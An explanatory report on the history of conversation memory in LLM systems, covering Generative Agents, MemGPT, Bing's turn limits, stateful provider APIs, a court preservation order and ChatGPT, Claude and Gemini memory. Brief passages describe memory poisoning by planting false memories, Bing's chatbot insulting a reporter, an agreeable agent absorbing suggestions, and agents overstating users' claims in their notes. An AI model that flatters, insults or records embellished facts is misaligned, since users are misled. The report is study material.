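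Conversations usually filled the context window before they used up the budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a window of about 4,000 tokens at release, so the eighth request in this example would have left almost no room for an answer. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) estimated that, with 1,000 tokens of instructions and 50 tokens a message, GPT-3.5 Turbo had room for about 60 messages and GPT-4 at release had room for about 140. Claude 2 had room for about 2,000, but the paper cited evidence that models made poor use of material in the middle of a long window.

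The simplest remedy was truncation, or dropping the oldest messages. If the application in the example sends at most the latest 2,000 tokens, the total falls from 105,000 to 37,000 tokens, and each request costs the same once the conversation reaches that limit. LangChain's *Chat history*, part of the documentation for a popular software library, tells developers to trim in this way but to keep the structure of the conversation valid. For instance, if they keep the result of a tool call, they must also keep the message that requested it. The drawback of truncation is that the model loses the information in the dropped messages, such as a name the user gave in the first one.

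Developers could also replace old messages with a summary. GovTech Singapore's course *LLMs Do Not Have Memory* recommends this partly because long histories slow down responses. A summary keeps something from every part of the conversation, but writing one requires guessing which details will matter later.

Retrieval avoids the guess by storing everything outside the model. On each request, the application searches the store and adds to the prompt only the passages that seem relevant, so the cost depends on how much it retrieves and hardly at all on the length of the history. Retrieval was probably the most important remedy for episodic boundedness, because a searchable store can span many conversations, whereas truncation makes a system forget even within one. Developers who built a store to save tokens already had most of what they needed to carry information from one conversation to the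 next.

### Generative Agents

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, used retrieval to give simulated characters memories of past events. They placed 25 characters in Smallville, a town in the style of the computer game The Sims, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate what the characters did and said. Single calls produced behaviour that was plausible at a given moment but implausible over a whole day. For example, the model would have Klaus, a student, eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1.

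Each character has a memory stream, a log in plain English of everything it has observed, such as "The refrigerator is empty". When the character has to act, software scores every entry in the log:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the entry, so it halves in just under six game days. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the entry goes into the log, such as 2 for cleaning a room or 8 for asking a crush out. For relevance, the software turns the entry and the current situation into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates their cosine similarity. It rescales all three quantities to run from 0 to 1, adds them, and puts the highest-scoring entries that fit into the prompt.

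Suppose a character is talking about a party. This morning's breakfast might score 1 for recency but only 0.1 each for importance and relevance, for a total of 1.2. A conversation about the party two days ago might score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, for a total of 1.7, so it would go into the prompt first. Recency is measured from the last time a memory was retrieved, not from the event itself, so a memory that is retrieved often stays easy to retrieve.

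With only raw observations to draw on, Klaus chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but barely knew, as someone to spend an hour with. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the software sends the model the latest 100 entries and asks for three high-level questions that can be answered from them. It searches the log with each question and asks the model to draw conclusions from the results, citing the supporting entries. The conclusions go back into the same log, where later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. Plans for the day also go into the log, and they stopped the repeated lunches.

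To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. They converted the rankings into ratings, much like those of chess players:

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Hired workers playing the character | 22.95 |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

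The comparison with people is weak evidence, because the workers were not writers or actors and their lead over the version without memory was not statistically significant. The measured differences between the software versions are more informative, though they may be too small, because the reduced versions answered questions after two days that the full design had simulated.

News also spread over those two days. At the start, only the character Isabella knew she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 of the 25 characters knew, and five of the twelve she had invited came. Four of those who stayed away said in interviews that they were interested but had made no plan to go.

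The errors came mostly from retrieval and embellishment. One character, Tom, retrieved his intention to discuss the local election at the party but not the news that there was a party, so he was unsure whether there was one. Another embellished her description of her neighbour Adam Smith, calling him the author of *The Wealth of Nations*.

Other characters suggested things for Isabella's party that had nothing to do with her interests, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely turned them down. Later she described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues attributed her agreeableness to how OpenAI had trained the model to follow instructions, but the memory stream carried the suggestions forward. This change was unintended, but Park and colleagues warned that someone could cause one deliberately by using a conversation to plant a memory of an event that never happened.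 They called this memory hacking, now usually called memory poisoning.

The simulation took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars in tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* still teaches the design as background.

### MemGPT

In Smallville, ordinary software chose what the model would see. MemGPT, designed by Packer and colleagues, lets the model make much of that choice. The design borrows from operating systems, which let a program use more memory than the computer has by moving data between fast memory and disk. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory and a database as the disk.

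The window has three parts. At the top are fixed instructions, which explain the memory system and how to use it. Below them is a block of notes on things like the user's preferences, and then a queue of recent messages that begins with a summary of older ones. Outside the window, one store holds every past message and another holds documents and longer notes. The model moves text between these places by function calls, which are pieces of output that name an operation for the software to carry out. With GPT-4's window of 8,192 tokens and the settings Packer and colleagues give as examples, a long conversation goes like this:

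1. A message arrives. The software adds it to the queue, saves a copy in the message store and runs the model.
2. When the window is 70 per cent full, at about 5,700 tokens, the software inserts a warning. The model can now call functions that copy important facts into the notes or the outside store.
3. When the window is full, the software removes about half a window's worth of messages. It has the model write a new summary, based on the old summary and the messages it has just removed.
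4. If the user later refers to something in those messages, the model can call a search function. The results come back a page at a time and join the queue.
5. The model can ask to run again after a function call, so it can search several times before it answers.

Each summary after the first is partly a summary of the previous one, so the context window gradually loses detail. The originals stay in the store indefinitely.

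The main test used conversations between pairs of people, held over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. Another model wrote questions that only a participant could answer, such as what a friend had bought on a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 answered 32.1 per cent correctly on its own and 92.5 per cent with MemGPT. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 38.7 to 66.9 per cent with MemGPT.

These results somewhat overstate MemGPT's advantage. MemGPT could search the full text of the earlier sessions, while the other models saw only a summary. But the full text would have fit in GPT-4's context window, since five sessions of a dozen messages, at 50 tokens each, come to only about 3,000 tokens. The test therefore shows that searching a transcript beats reading a summary of it, but not whether MemGPT beats resending the whole transcript. Packer and colleagues also told MemGPT to give its best guess, while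 they told the other models to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked information.

A second test gives stronger evidence. It used 140 pairs of random identifiers, and looking up one identifier could lead to another that the model also had to look up. GPT-4 alone got no answers right once three extra lookups were needed, but with MemGPT it could handle four, the most that Packer and colleagues tested. The newer GPT-4 Turbo did worse than GPT-4 when both used MemGPT, because it stopped looking too soon. MemGPT also often stopped searching Wikipedia before going through all the results.

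*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) treats MemGPT, which later became a platform called Letta, as the foundational work of its kind. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), MemGPT's weak point is choosing what to move between the context window and storage. If the model archives too much, nothing in the window may indicate that a crucial fact is in storage, which the survey calls "memory blindness". Good long-term memory also requires a system to update facts that have changed and decline questions it cannot answer, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*.

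In MemGPT, either a user message or a timer can start the model, so it can run with nobody present. It does not have to wait for someone to type after every reply, unlike a chatbot that keeps its history but responds only to user messages.

### Microsoft's five-turn limit

While these researchers were looking for ways to keep more history, Microsoft found a reason to keep less in the chatbot it added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), each call sent the model the user's prompt, the recent conversation, Microsoft's instructions and search results, so the model worked partly from the chatbot's earlier replies.

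Some of the conversations went badly wrong. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that the chatbot insulted Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter, at length and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Mollman (2023) writes in *Fortune* that a two-hour conversation left Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* "deeply unsettled".

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported problems in sessions of 15 or more questions and offered two explanations. A very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes answered in the tone of the questions. Both explanations attributed the problems to the accumulated text, so if they were right, discarding that text would solve the problems.

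On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing chat users to 5 turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day, as announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Microsoft cleared the context "so the model won't get confused". The company expected most people not to mind, because the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages.

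Microsoft raised the limits within a week, to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, because enough users objected to them. *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* says that many users had asked for longer chats back, and that internal testing would not typically have turned up such long and intricate conversations. This is a good argument for short sessions, since testers can try a great many five-turn conversations, but without a limit users will eventually go further than the testers did.

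The cap's effectiveness is hard to judge because Microsoft published no comparison of replies before and after, and it was changing the product daily in other ways. Later experiments support the idea that long conversations can weaken a model's safeguards. But the cap did not restrict topics, and a determined user could still have provoked the chatbot within five turns or pasted an old conversation into a new one.

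Microsoft kept raising Bing's chat limits. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reports an increase to 10 turns per session and 120 per day, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports limits of 20 and 200 by 25 March. In April, Microsoft still listed the cap among its safety measures, under the heading "Limiting conversational drift". When the limits reached 30 and 300, Bing was already saving conversations, and Search Engine Land's *Bing Chat increases chat turns, adds visuals to travel queries* notes that users could reopen and continue chats that had hit the old limit.

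In May 2023, Microsoft's *Announcing the next wave of AI innovation with Microsoft Bing and Edge* presented saved chats as a move away from "single use chat/search sessions". Microsoft was also exploring ways to carry context from one chat into the next, less than three months after it had begun clearing that context every five turns.

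## Conversation state moves to the provider's servers, 2023–2026

Bing's users could now return to a saved chat, but developers who built on OpenAI's API still had to store conversations themselves. In November 2023, OpenAI introduced the Assistants API, which stored conversations on OpenAI's servers. An application could continue a conversation by sending its ID with the new message, without resending the earlier ones.

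OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* describes how this worked. An assistant held a model, standing instructions and a list of tools. A thread held the messages of one conversation. To get a reply, the application added the user's message to the thread, started a "run" of the assistant on that thread, checked once a second until the run finished, and fetched the newest message. In OpenAI's sample chat program, the developer stores only a table matching each user's session to a thread identifier.

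In March 2025, OpenAI introduced the Responses API, a newer alternative to Chat Completions. It still takes a request and returns a response, but OpenAI saves the response so that a later request can refer to it. OpenAI later added the Conversations API, which gives a whole conversation a lasting identifier. Unlike threads, which could hold only messages, a conversation can also hold tool calls and their results.

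OpenAI reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer, perform better with the Responses API because it can preserve that text and the tool results between turns. The gain in OpenAI's own tests was small, at 3 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems.

The Responses API also lets a model take many actions in a single request. The model can search the web, run code, read the results and call more tools before it answers. Developers can cap the number of tool calls, but OpenAI's example response leaves that setting empty.

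OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026. OpenAI had told developers in an earlier version of the guide that it would not provide an automated tool for turning threads into conversations. The call that fetched a thread's messages no longer works, and OpenAI advises using copies the application has already stored. A developer who followed the sample program and saved only the identifiers has no copies. Storage on a provider's servers can therefore end sooner than the developer wants, as well as continue longer.

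### One chained request

OpenAI's guide to the Responses API shows how two requests link together, using a question about Paris:

| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| The client sends | "What is the capital of France?" | "And its population?" and the identifier of the first response |
| The server looks up | Nothing | The saved question and answer |
| The model receives | The question | The first question, its answer and the new question |
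| The server saves | The exchange, under a new identifier | The new exchange, with a link to the first |

If the first request had referred to an earlier response, the server would have included that response too, and so on back to the start of the chain.

The server does not, however, carry over standing instructions that the developer puts in the request's separate instructions field, so the application has to send them with every request. If a travel company's first request includes an instruction to discuss only travel and the second leaves it out, the model receives the whole conversation without the restriction. The mistake is easy to miss because the earlier replies may keep the model on topic for a while.

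Chains can also branch. Two requests could name the same first response, one asking about the population of Paris and the other about its mayor, and neither branch would contain the other. By contrast, every request that uses a conversation object adds to the same record. OpenAI suggests using one object across sessions, devices or jobs. A customer's phone and a company's nightly billing program could therefore share a history, and a problem in one could affect the other.

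Storing a transcript on the provider's server does not guarantee that it is accurate. A developer can create a conversation from a list of existing messages, including ones labelled as the assistant's. OpenAI recommended this method for restoring old threads. A response that OpenAI's server saved directly from the model is better evidence of what the model produced than a message the developer supplied.

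### Why the model is still stateless

Let h(id) be the history that the server has stored under an identifier, and x the new message. The model's answer is then

y ~ π(· | h(id), x)

The model receives the same text as if the client had sent h and x together, so a different machine could handle each request.

OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless" and, on the same page, calls the Responses API stateful. Both descriptions are reasonable because the first applies to the model's computation and the second to the service. Calls to the service are no longer stateless, since the answer depends on something outside the request. For example, a request containing "And its population?" and the identifier of a stored conversation about Paris gets an answer about Paris only while the server still has that record.

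An investigator who has a complete log of a client's Chat Completions requests has all the text the developer supplied to the model. With a chain, the log might contain only three words and an identifier, so the investigator would also need the provider's records to work out what the system did.

Chaining reduces what the client has to upload, but OpenAI still bills for all the earlier tokens in the chain. Caching lowers the price of some of these tokens, and in OpenAI's internal tests it was 40 to 80 per cent more effective with Responses than with Chat Completions. A long chain eventually needs shortening to fit the context window.

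### How long OpenAI keeps the history

As of October 2026, OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default. Developers can view saved responses in a dashboard or retrieve them through the API, and can turn off storage by setting "store" to false. If a request names a conversation, the response's contents are added to that conversation and are no longer subject to the 30-day limit, which doesn't apply to conversations.

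A customer can resume a support chat after six weeks if the developer stored it as a conversation, but if the developer used a chain of saved responses, the application would probably have to supply the history itself.

OpenAI also stores Chat Completions by default for new accounts, although later requests through that interface cannot refer to them. Developers who want OpenAI to keep no history now have to request that, whereas in 2020 those who wanted GPT-3 to have a history had to build the storage themselves.

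A saved response affects a later answer only if a later request refers to it by its identifier, directly or through a chain. In Smallville, the software instead searched each character's whole past and selected what to retrieve. Carry-over by identifier is easier to control, because an application can start fresh by leaving out the identifier, and a reviewer can follow the links to see which earlier material reached the model. But the link carries over everything, so a developer who reuses a conversation for a new task also reuses any mistakes or hostile text it has picked up.

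Developers who turn storage off can resend the history themselves. An intermediate option is to keep a connection open between requests while the server holds recent responses in its working memory. If the response a client refers to is no longer in working memory or storage, the client has to resend the full history.

### Anthropic, Google and hosted agents

Anthropic's main interface still requires the application to send the conversation history. Anthropic is testing short-lived message threads, which can save developers from resending text during a burst of work but cannot serve as a long-term record. Google's Interactions API, introduced in December 2025, is closer to OpenAI's design. It stores exchanges by default, and a new request can refer to an earlier exchange.

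In a hosted agent service, the provider takes over more of the developer's work. It stores the conversation history and also runs the harness, the software that calls the model in a loop and connects it to tools. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced a preview of one such service, Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, on 2 December 2026. Bedrock is the part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that runs AI models from many companies. Anthropic supplies the model and the harness, and AWS operates the service.

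The company that holds an agent's state may therefore have neither built the application nor trained the model. On the same day, Amazon announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres through Bedrock, where model providers have no access to customer content. This is good for privacy but makes it harder for Anthropic to look for misuse that is visible only across several interactions. AWS or the customer would have to look for it instead.

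### When "stateless" decided which cloud could sell a model

OpenAI's own agent service on Bedrock came out of a deal in which the word "stateless" had large commercial consequences. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner since 2019, had exclusive rights to host OpenAI's API on its Azure cloud. On 27 February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion first and the rest once certain conditions were met. The two companies would also develop a "Stateful Runtime Environment", a Bedrock service that would let agents keep context, remember earlier work and use software tools.

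OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) argued that stateless APIs suit simple uses, such as answering a single prompt. Business processes often have many steps and have to wait for approvals or other systems. With a stateless API, the developer has to decide how to store state, handle errors and resume interrupted work. The new environment would carry forward the history, the state of tools and workflows, the use of the computing environment, and the agent's identity and permissions.

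Most of that list goes beyond conversation. An agent that processes invoices, for example, might stop overnight until a manager approves a payment. In the morning it would resume with its half-finished workflow and its access to the accounts system. A chained response passes text to the next step, but this kind of service also passes the authority to act. That could let an agent use a permission long after the task that justified it has ended. Persistence could also be a safeguard, since a restriction set at the start would still apply at the fiftieth step without the developer resending it.

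In a joint statement with OpenAI on the same day, Microsoft (2026) announced that Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider of "stateless OpenAI APIs". Any stateless calls resulting from OpenAI's work with Amazon or another company would also run on Azure. VentureBeat quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, making the same distinction. It advised businesses to use Azure for jobs like summarising text and AWS for agents that need to remember their work over several weeks.

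The public statements did not define "stateless", and stateless and stateful services are hard to tell apart technically. An agent in a stateful environment still makes a series of model calls, each of which computes an answer from the text it receives. OpenAI had committed to using about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, partly to support the new environment, which suggests that many of those calls would run at AWS. If so, the two categories were different products that relied on the same kind of computation.

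Some products would have been difficult to classify as stateful or stateless. A customer could open a stateful environment, ask one question and close it, with much the same result as a stateless call. OpenAI described its Responses API as stateful, but the API was also the standard way to reach the models that Azure had the exclusive right to host. The distinction may have been good enough for companies that could negotiate doubtful cases, but a safety rule for stateful systems would need to specify what persists, for how long and who can delete it.

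The arrangement lasted two months. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that let OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it was no longer exclusive. New OpenAI products would still come to Azure first unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the companies had left the section on the API unchanged when they loosened other exclusive terms in January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that, in exchange for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products.

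The next day, OpenAI (2026) launched its ordinary models, its coding agent Codex, and Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents on AWS, all in limited preview. According to The Next Web, Managed Agents is what the Stateful Runtime Environment became. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI* describes the product as combining OpenAI's models, the harness from Codex, and AWS's own platform for running agents. Each agent has its own identity and a defined set of permissions, and its memory stays inside AWS.

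The ordinary models, which the February terms had reserved for Azure, became widely available on AWS before the managed agents did. They rolled out on Bedrock in June, and Amazon later made the GPT-5.6 family generally available (Amazon, 2026). The managed agents were still in public preview on 1 December, according to OpenAI (2026).

### A court order against deletion

A provider follows its documented data retention rules unless a higher authority overrides them. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep data that it would normally have deleted.

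The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they infringed its copyright by training models on its articles. The Times and other publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's logs for signs that the chatbot had reproduced their work. In January 2025, the magistrate judge refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for these deletions and that many privacy laws provided for them.

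By May, OpenAI had not told the court that it had taken such steps or would take them without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with API customers who had no zero-retention agreement. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and API logs within 30 days, but under the order it had to store them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations.

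Nothing in this separate system went into later prompts, so the order greatly extended how long the data existed but did not affect carry-over. The order did show that a promise to delete data is a weaker protection than never storing it. Customers with zero-retention agreements were unaffected because OpenAI had no record of their prompts or answers to preserve. Turning off the "store" option was probably not enough to keep data out of the order's reach, since OpenAI keeps separate logs for abuse monitoring and exempted only those API customers who had such an agreement. A designer who relies on a system erasing its data after each task should ask what would happen if a court, or anyone else with the power, forbade the erasure.

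OpenAI appealed the order and lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that on 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the chats that remain after ordinary deletion are a biased sample, missing the ones the publishers would most like to see. Someone investigating harm by an AI system would face the same problem if its users or operators could erase its history.

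OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The parties had agreed to this, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved it on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had identified, wherever those accounts were.

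A separate dispute concerned the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. On 5 January 2026, the court upheld orders that OpenAI give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI states in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied, and that the Times had originally asked for 1.4 billion conversations. People outside OpenAI could therefore examine conversations that users had probably thought were private, though controls limited what they could copy or print.

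The dispute over deleted data continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, including ChatGPT logs. OpenAI called the allegations false and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people uninvolved in the case, according to the Associated Press's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the copyright claims without a trial.

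## Assistants that remember across conversations, 2024–2026

A conversation that a developer stores through OpenAI's API affects a later answer only if the application refers to it. Memory features in consumer chatbots instead select material from a person's old conversations and add it to new ones, usually without the person asking. Most AI users probably first encountered information carrying over between tasks this way.

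### ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details on its own. For example, if a parent had mentioned that their toddler loved jellyfish, ChatGPT might later suggest a jellyfish in a party hat when asked to help with a birthday card. Users could view the list of saved memories and delete items from it. By September 2024, free users generally had the feature too.

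The model added to this list only during a conversation, and it relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of how the feature developed, compares the experience to "talking to someone who took a few notes" and forgot everything else. The notes also became outdated, so someone who had once asked about dinner in Singapore could keep getting recommendations for restaurants there after flying home.

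On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Paying customers got this first, and free users got a lighter version in June. A background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", goes through the chat history and writes notes on the user without a request.

Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, complained that he could no longer control what went into the model's context. When he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives, because it had his location from earlier chats.

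In June 2026, an improved version of dreaming replaced the list as the main system, though users can switch back. Dreaming revises its notes as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Users can read and correct a summary of the notes. The Decoder reports that the summary has categories such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI also doubled the memory capacity of its Plus and Pro plans, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

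By late October 2026, ChatGPT's memory could draw on more than chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Some of ChatGPT's information about a user may therefore come from text someone else wrote, which matters for memory poisoning.

OpenAI implied in an April 2025 notice that ChatGPT would use past chats unless the user had already opted out of memory. Even with memory off, OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of context from earlier chats for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

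OpenAI now treats reading from memory and writing to it as separate permissions. A temporary chat writes nothing to memory and by default reads nothing from it, but since August 2026 users can choose to let it read when they start the chat. A locked chat, which the user opens with a PIN, can read from regular memory, but new messages in it stay out of other chats. Projects can have their own memory, which exchanges nothing with the rest of the account.

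A temporary chat that neither reads nor writes memory comes closest to the stateless call of 2020. One that reads memory but doesn't write to it is only partly stateless. It fails the carry-over test because the user's history can change its answers, but it saves nothing for later chats.

### Claude and Gemini

The earlier version of Claude's memory summarised a user's chats every 24 hours and supplied the summary to every new conversation outside projects. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the current version, in which Claude saves notes by topic during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude will already have the new date in the next conversation.

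Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, uses the same notes when it runs in the cloud, and chat can draw on what comes up in Cowork. A remark in one conversation can therefore affect a task that an agent carries out with tools. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who discusses a conference agenda in chat and later has Cowork build the budget with the right headcount, city and speakers.

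Paying users can also have Claude search their old chats. Each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, so the user can see that it happened.

Gemini's memory began with instructions that users typed in or asked it to save, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. On 13 August 2025, 9to5Google (2025) reported that Google was adding a setting, on by default, that let Gemini use past chats automatically, starting in selected countries. The setting was also on by default when it reached the UK, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. By October 2026, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* listed Memory among the features for which Google relies on the user's consent under EU and UK data protection law.

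| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for personal accounts | On unless the user had opted out, by the 2025 notice | On | On at launch |
| What users can read | A summary that may leave things out, and sources for some answers | A list of every topic, each in a short file | Saved information and, for eligible users, a memory summary |
| What can outlast a deleted chat | Saved memories from that chat | Topics from that chat | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years |

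Businesses get more cautious default settings. Anthropic leaves memory off for Team and Enterprise customers until an owner turns it on, and OpenAI does the same with its improved memory in healthcare and other regulated workspaces.

### One allergy, from chat to prompt

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into phases, of which the first three are writing, storing and retrieving. For example, a hypothetical user named Nadia asks an assistant for packed-lunch ideas in March and mentions that she is allergic to peanuts.

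The system first has to decide whether to save anything. In one design, the model calls a save function during the conversation. In another, a background process reads the chat later and picks out what seems useful. By default, Claude saves nothing about health, including allergies. Users can turn on a setting for sensitive topics, and Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy and a week of recipes. In 2024 OpenAI was likewise steering ChatGPT away from saving health details unless the user asked. These are sensible privacy defaults, but a user who assumes the assistant has saved a dangerous allergy may be wrong.

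The software now stores a line such as "Nadia is allergic to peanuts", ideally with the date and a link to the original chat. It may also compute a vector for the line, as the Smallville software did, so that later searches can match it by meaning. The exact wording matters. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. If Nadia had written "I think peanuts might disagree with me", the agent could still have recorded "allergic".

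By June the store also holds "cooks Thai food most weeks" and "is hosting a dinner for six". A background process merges the entries into a short paragraph on Nadia and food. Merging saves space and lets the system remove duplicates, but it can blur "allergic to peanuts" into "avoids some ingredients". Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the one precise detail a later action needs and still score well on overall recall. In another experiment that Lin and colleagues cite, changing the order in which a system consolidated its experiences could also change its later behaviour, even though each experience was valid.

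In July, Nadia opens a new chat and asks for a satay recipe. A search for related entries will probably find her peanut allergy, because satay sauce usually contains peanuts. The search is less likely to find it if she asks what to bring to the office picnic, which has no obvious connection with allergies. A system can avoid this risk by supplying the same summary to every conversation, but this uses extra tokens each time. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve the answer. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends using a saved memory rather than chat history for anything the user always wants ChatGPT to keep in mind.

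The software then inserts what it found into the prompt, perhaps as "The user cooks Thai food and is allergic to peanuts", along with Nadia's question. The inserted text is the r in the earlier formula y ~ π(· | x, r). The model may still fail to use it. If writing, merging, retrieving and using the fact each succeeded 95 per cent of the time, independently, the allergy would affect the answer about 81 per cent of the time.

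In September an allergist tells Nadia that she is allergic to cashews and can eat peanuts, and she passes this on to the assistant. The assistant should replace the old entry. If it adds a second one instead, later searches may return either or both. OpenAI's older list had this fault. Thurrott quotes the company's admission that saved memories could contradict one another.

Correcting the entry may not be enough, because the sentence about peanuts is still in the March chat. A system that searches old conversations can find it again and must then use the dates to work out which statement is current. If it gets this wrong, it could suggest a peanut-free curry that contains cashews to Nadia.

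### Deleting the allergy

Suppose Nadia wants the assistant to have no record of her allergies. Deleting the chat in ChatGPT may leave a separate saved memory, and deleting that memory does not remove the chat. OpenAI tells users to delete both and to remove the information from the memory summary, stored files and connected apps. It may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

Some of the controls do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact but leaves the original source in place. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, so if a user later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new notes from the same conversations. Disconnecting an app stops future access to it, but information already retrieved from it stays in old chats.

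Claude's rules for deleting memories have changed in a way that users could easily miss. Under the earlier design, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the summary. Now the topics Claude saved from it remain until the user deletes them separately. Nadia can see and remove each topic more easily than she could a sentence in an automatic summary, but she has to remember to look. She can also reset Claude's memory, which permanently deletes everything in it, including her project memories.

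Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. Human reviewers read some chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. The retained copies are a privacy concern, but they probably don't carry information into the user's later chats, since Google keeps them to improve its services and not to answer that user's next question.

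### Memory in plain files

Coding agents mostly store their memory in text files alongside the code. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) built a realistic example of this for a fictional software engineer, Jordan Kim. One folder holds Jordan's coding projects and another holds personal matters such as finances. Each folder has its own instruction file, and a top-level one applies to everything. Other files record Jordan's preferred tools, past design decisions and investing goals.

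Anthropic's Claude Code looks for instruction files named CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex looks for AGENTS.md. In this workspace, the agent's software loads those files automatically when a session starts. They include instructions to read the workspace's other files, which enter the context only if the agent reads them. A rule such as "run the tests before every commit" is therefore safer in CLAUDE.md than in a file of general notes.

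Users usually write the first version of these files. They can then ask the agent to record what it learned in a session, or set up a routine that does so when the session ends. The next session starts from the updated file, which the agent has now partly written. Nadia's allergy would go through much the same steps here, except that she would correct the record by changing one line in a file.

MEMORY.md, a file of notes managed by Claude Code's software, is less visible because it is kept in a configuration folder outside the project. Gadgil and colleagues describe this kind of memory as opaque to the user, which seems slightly too strong because the notes are plain text and a user who finds the folder can open them. But few people are likely to check a folder they did not create.

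Developers who build their own agents can use the same approach. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model issues commands to view, create, edit or delete files in a directory, and the developer's software carries them out. The developer decides where the files are stored and can refuse a change.

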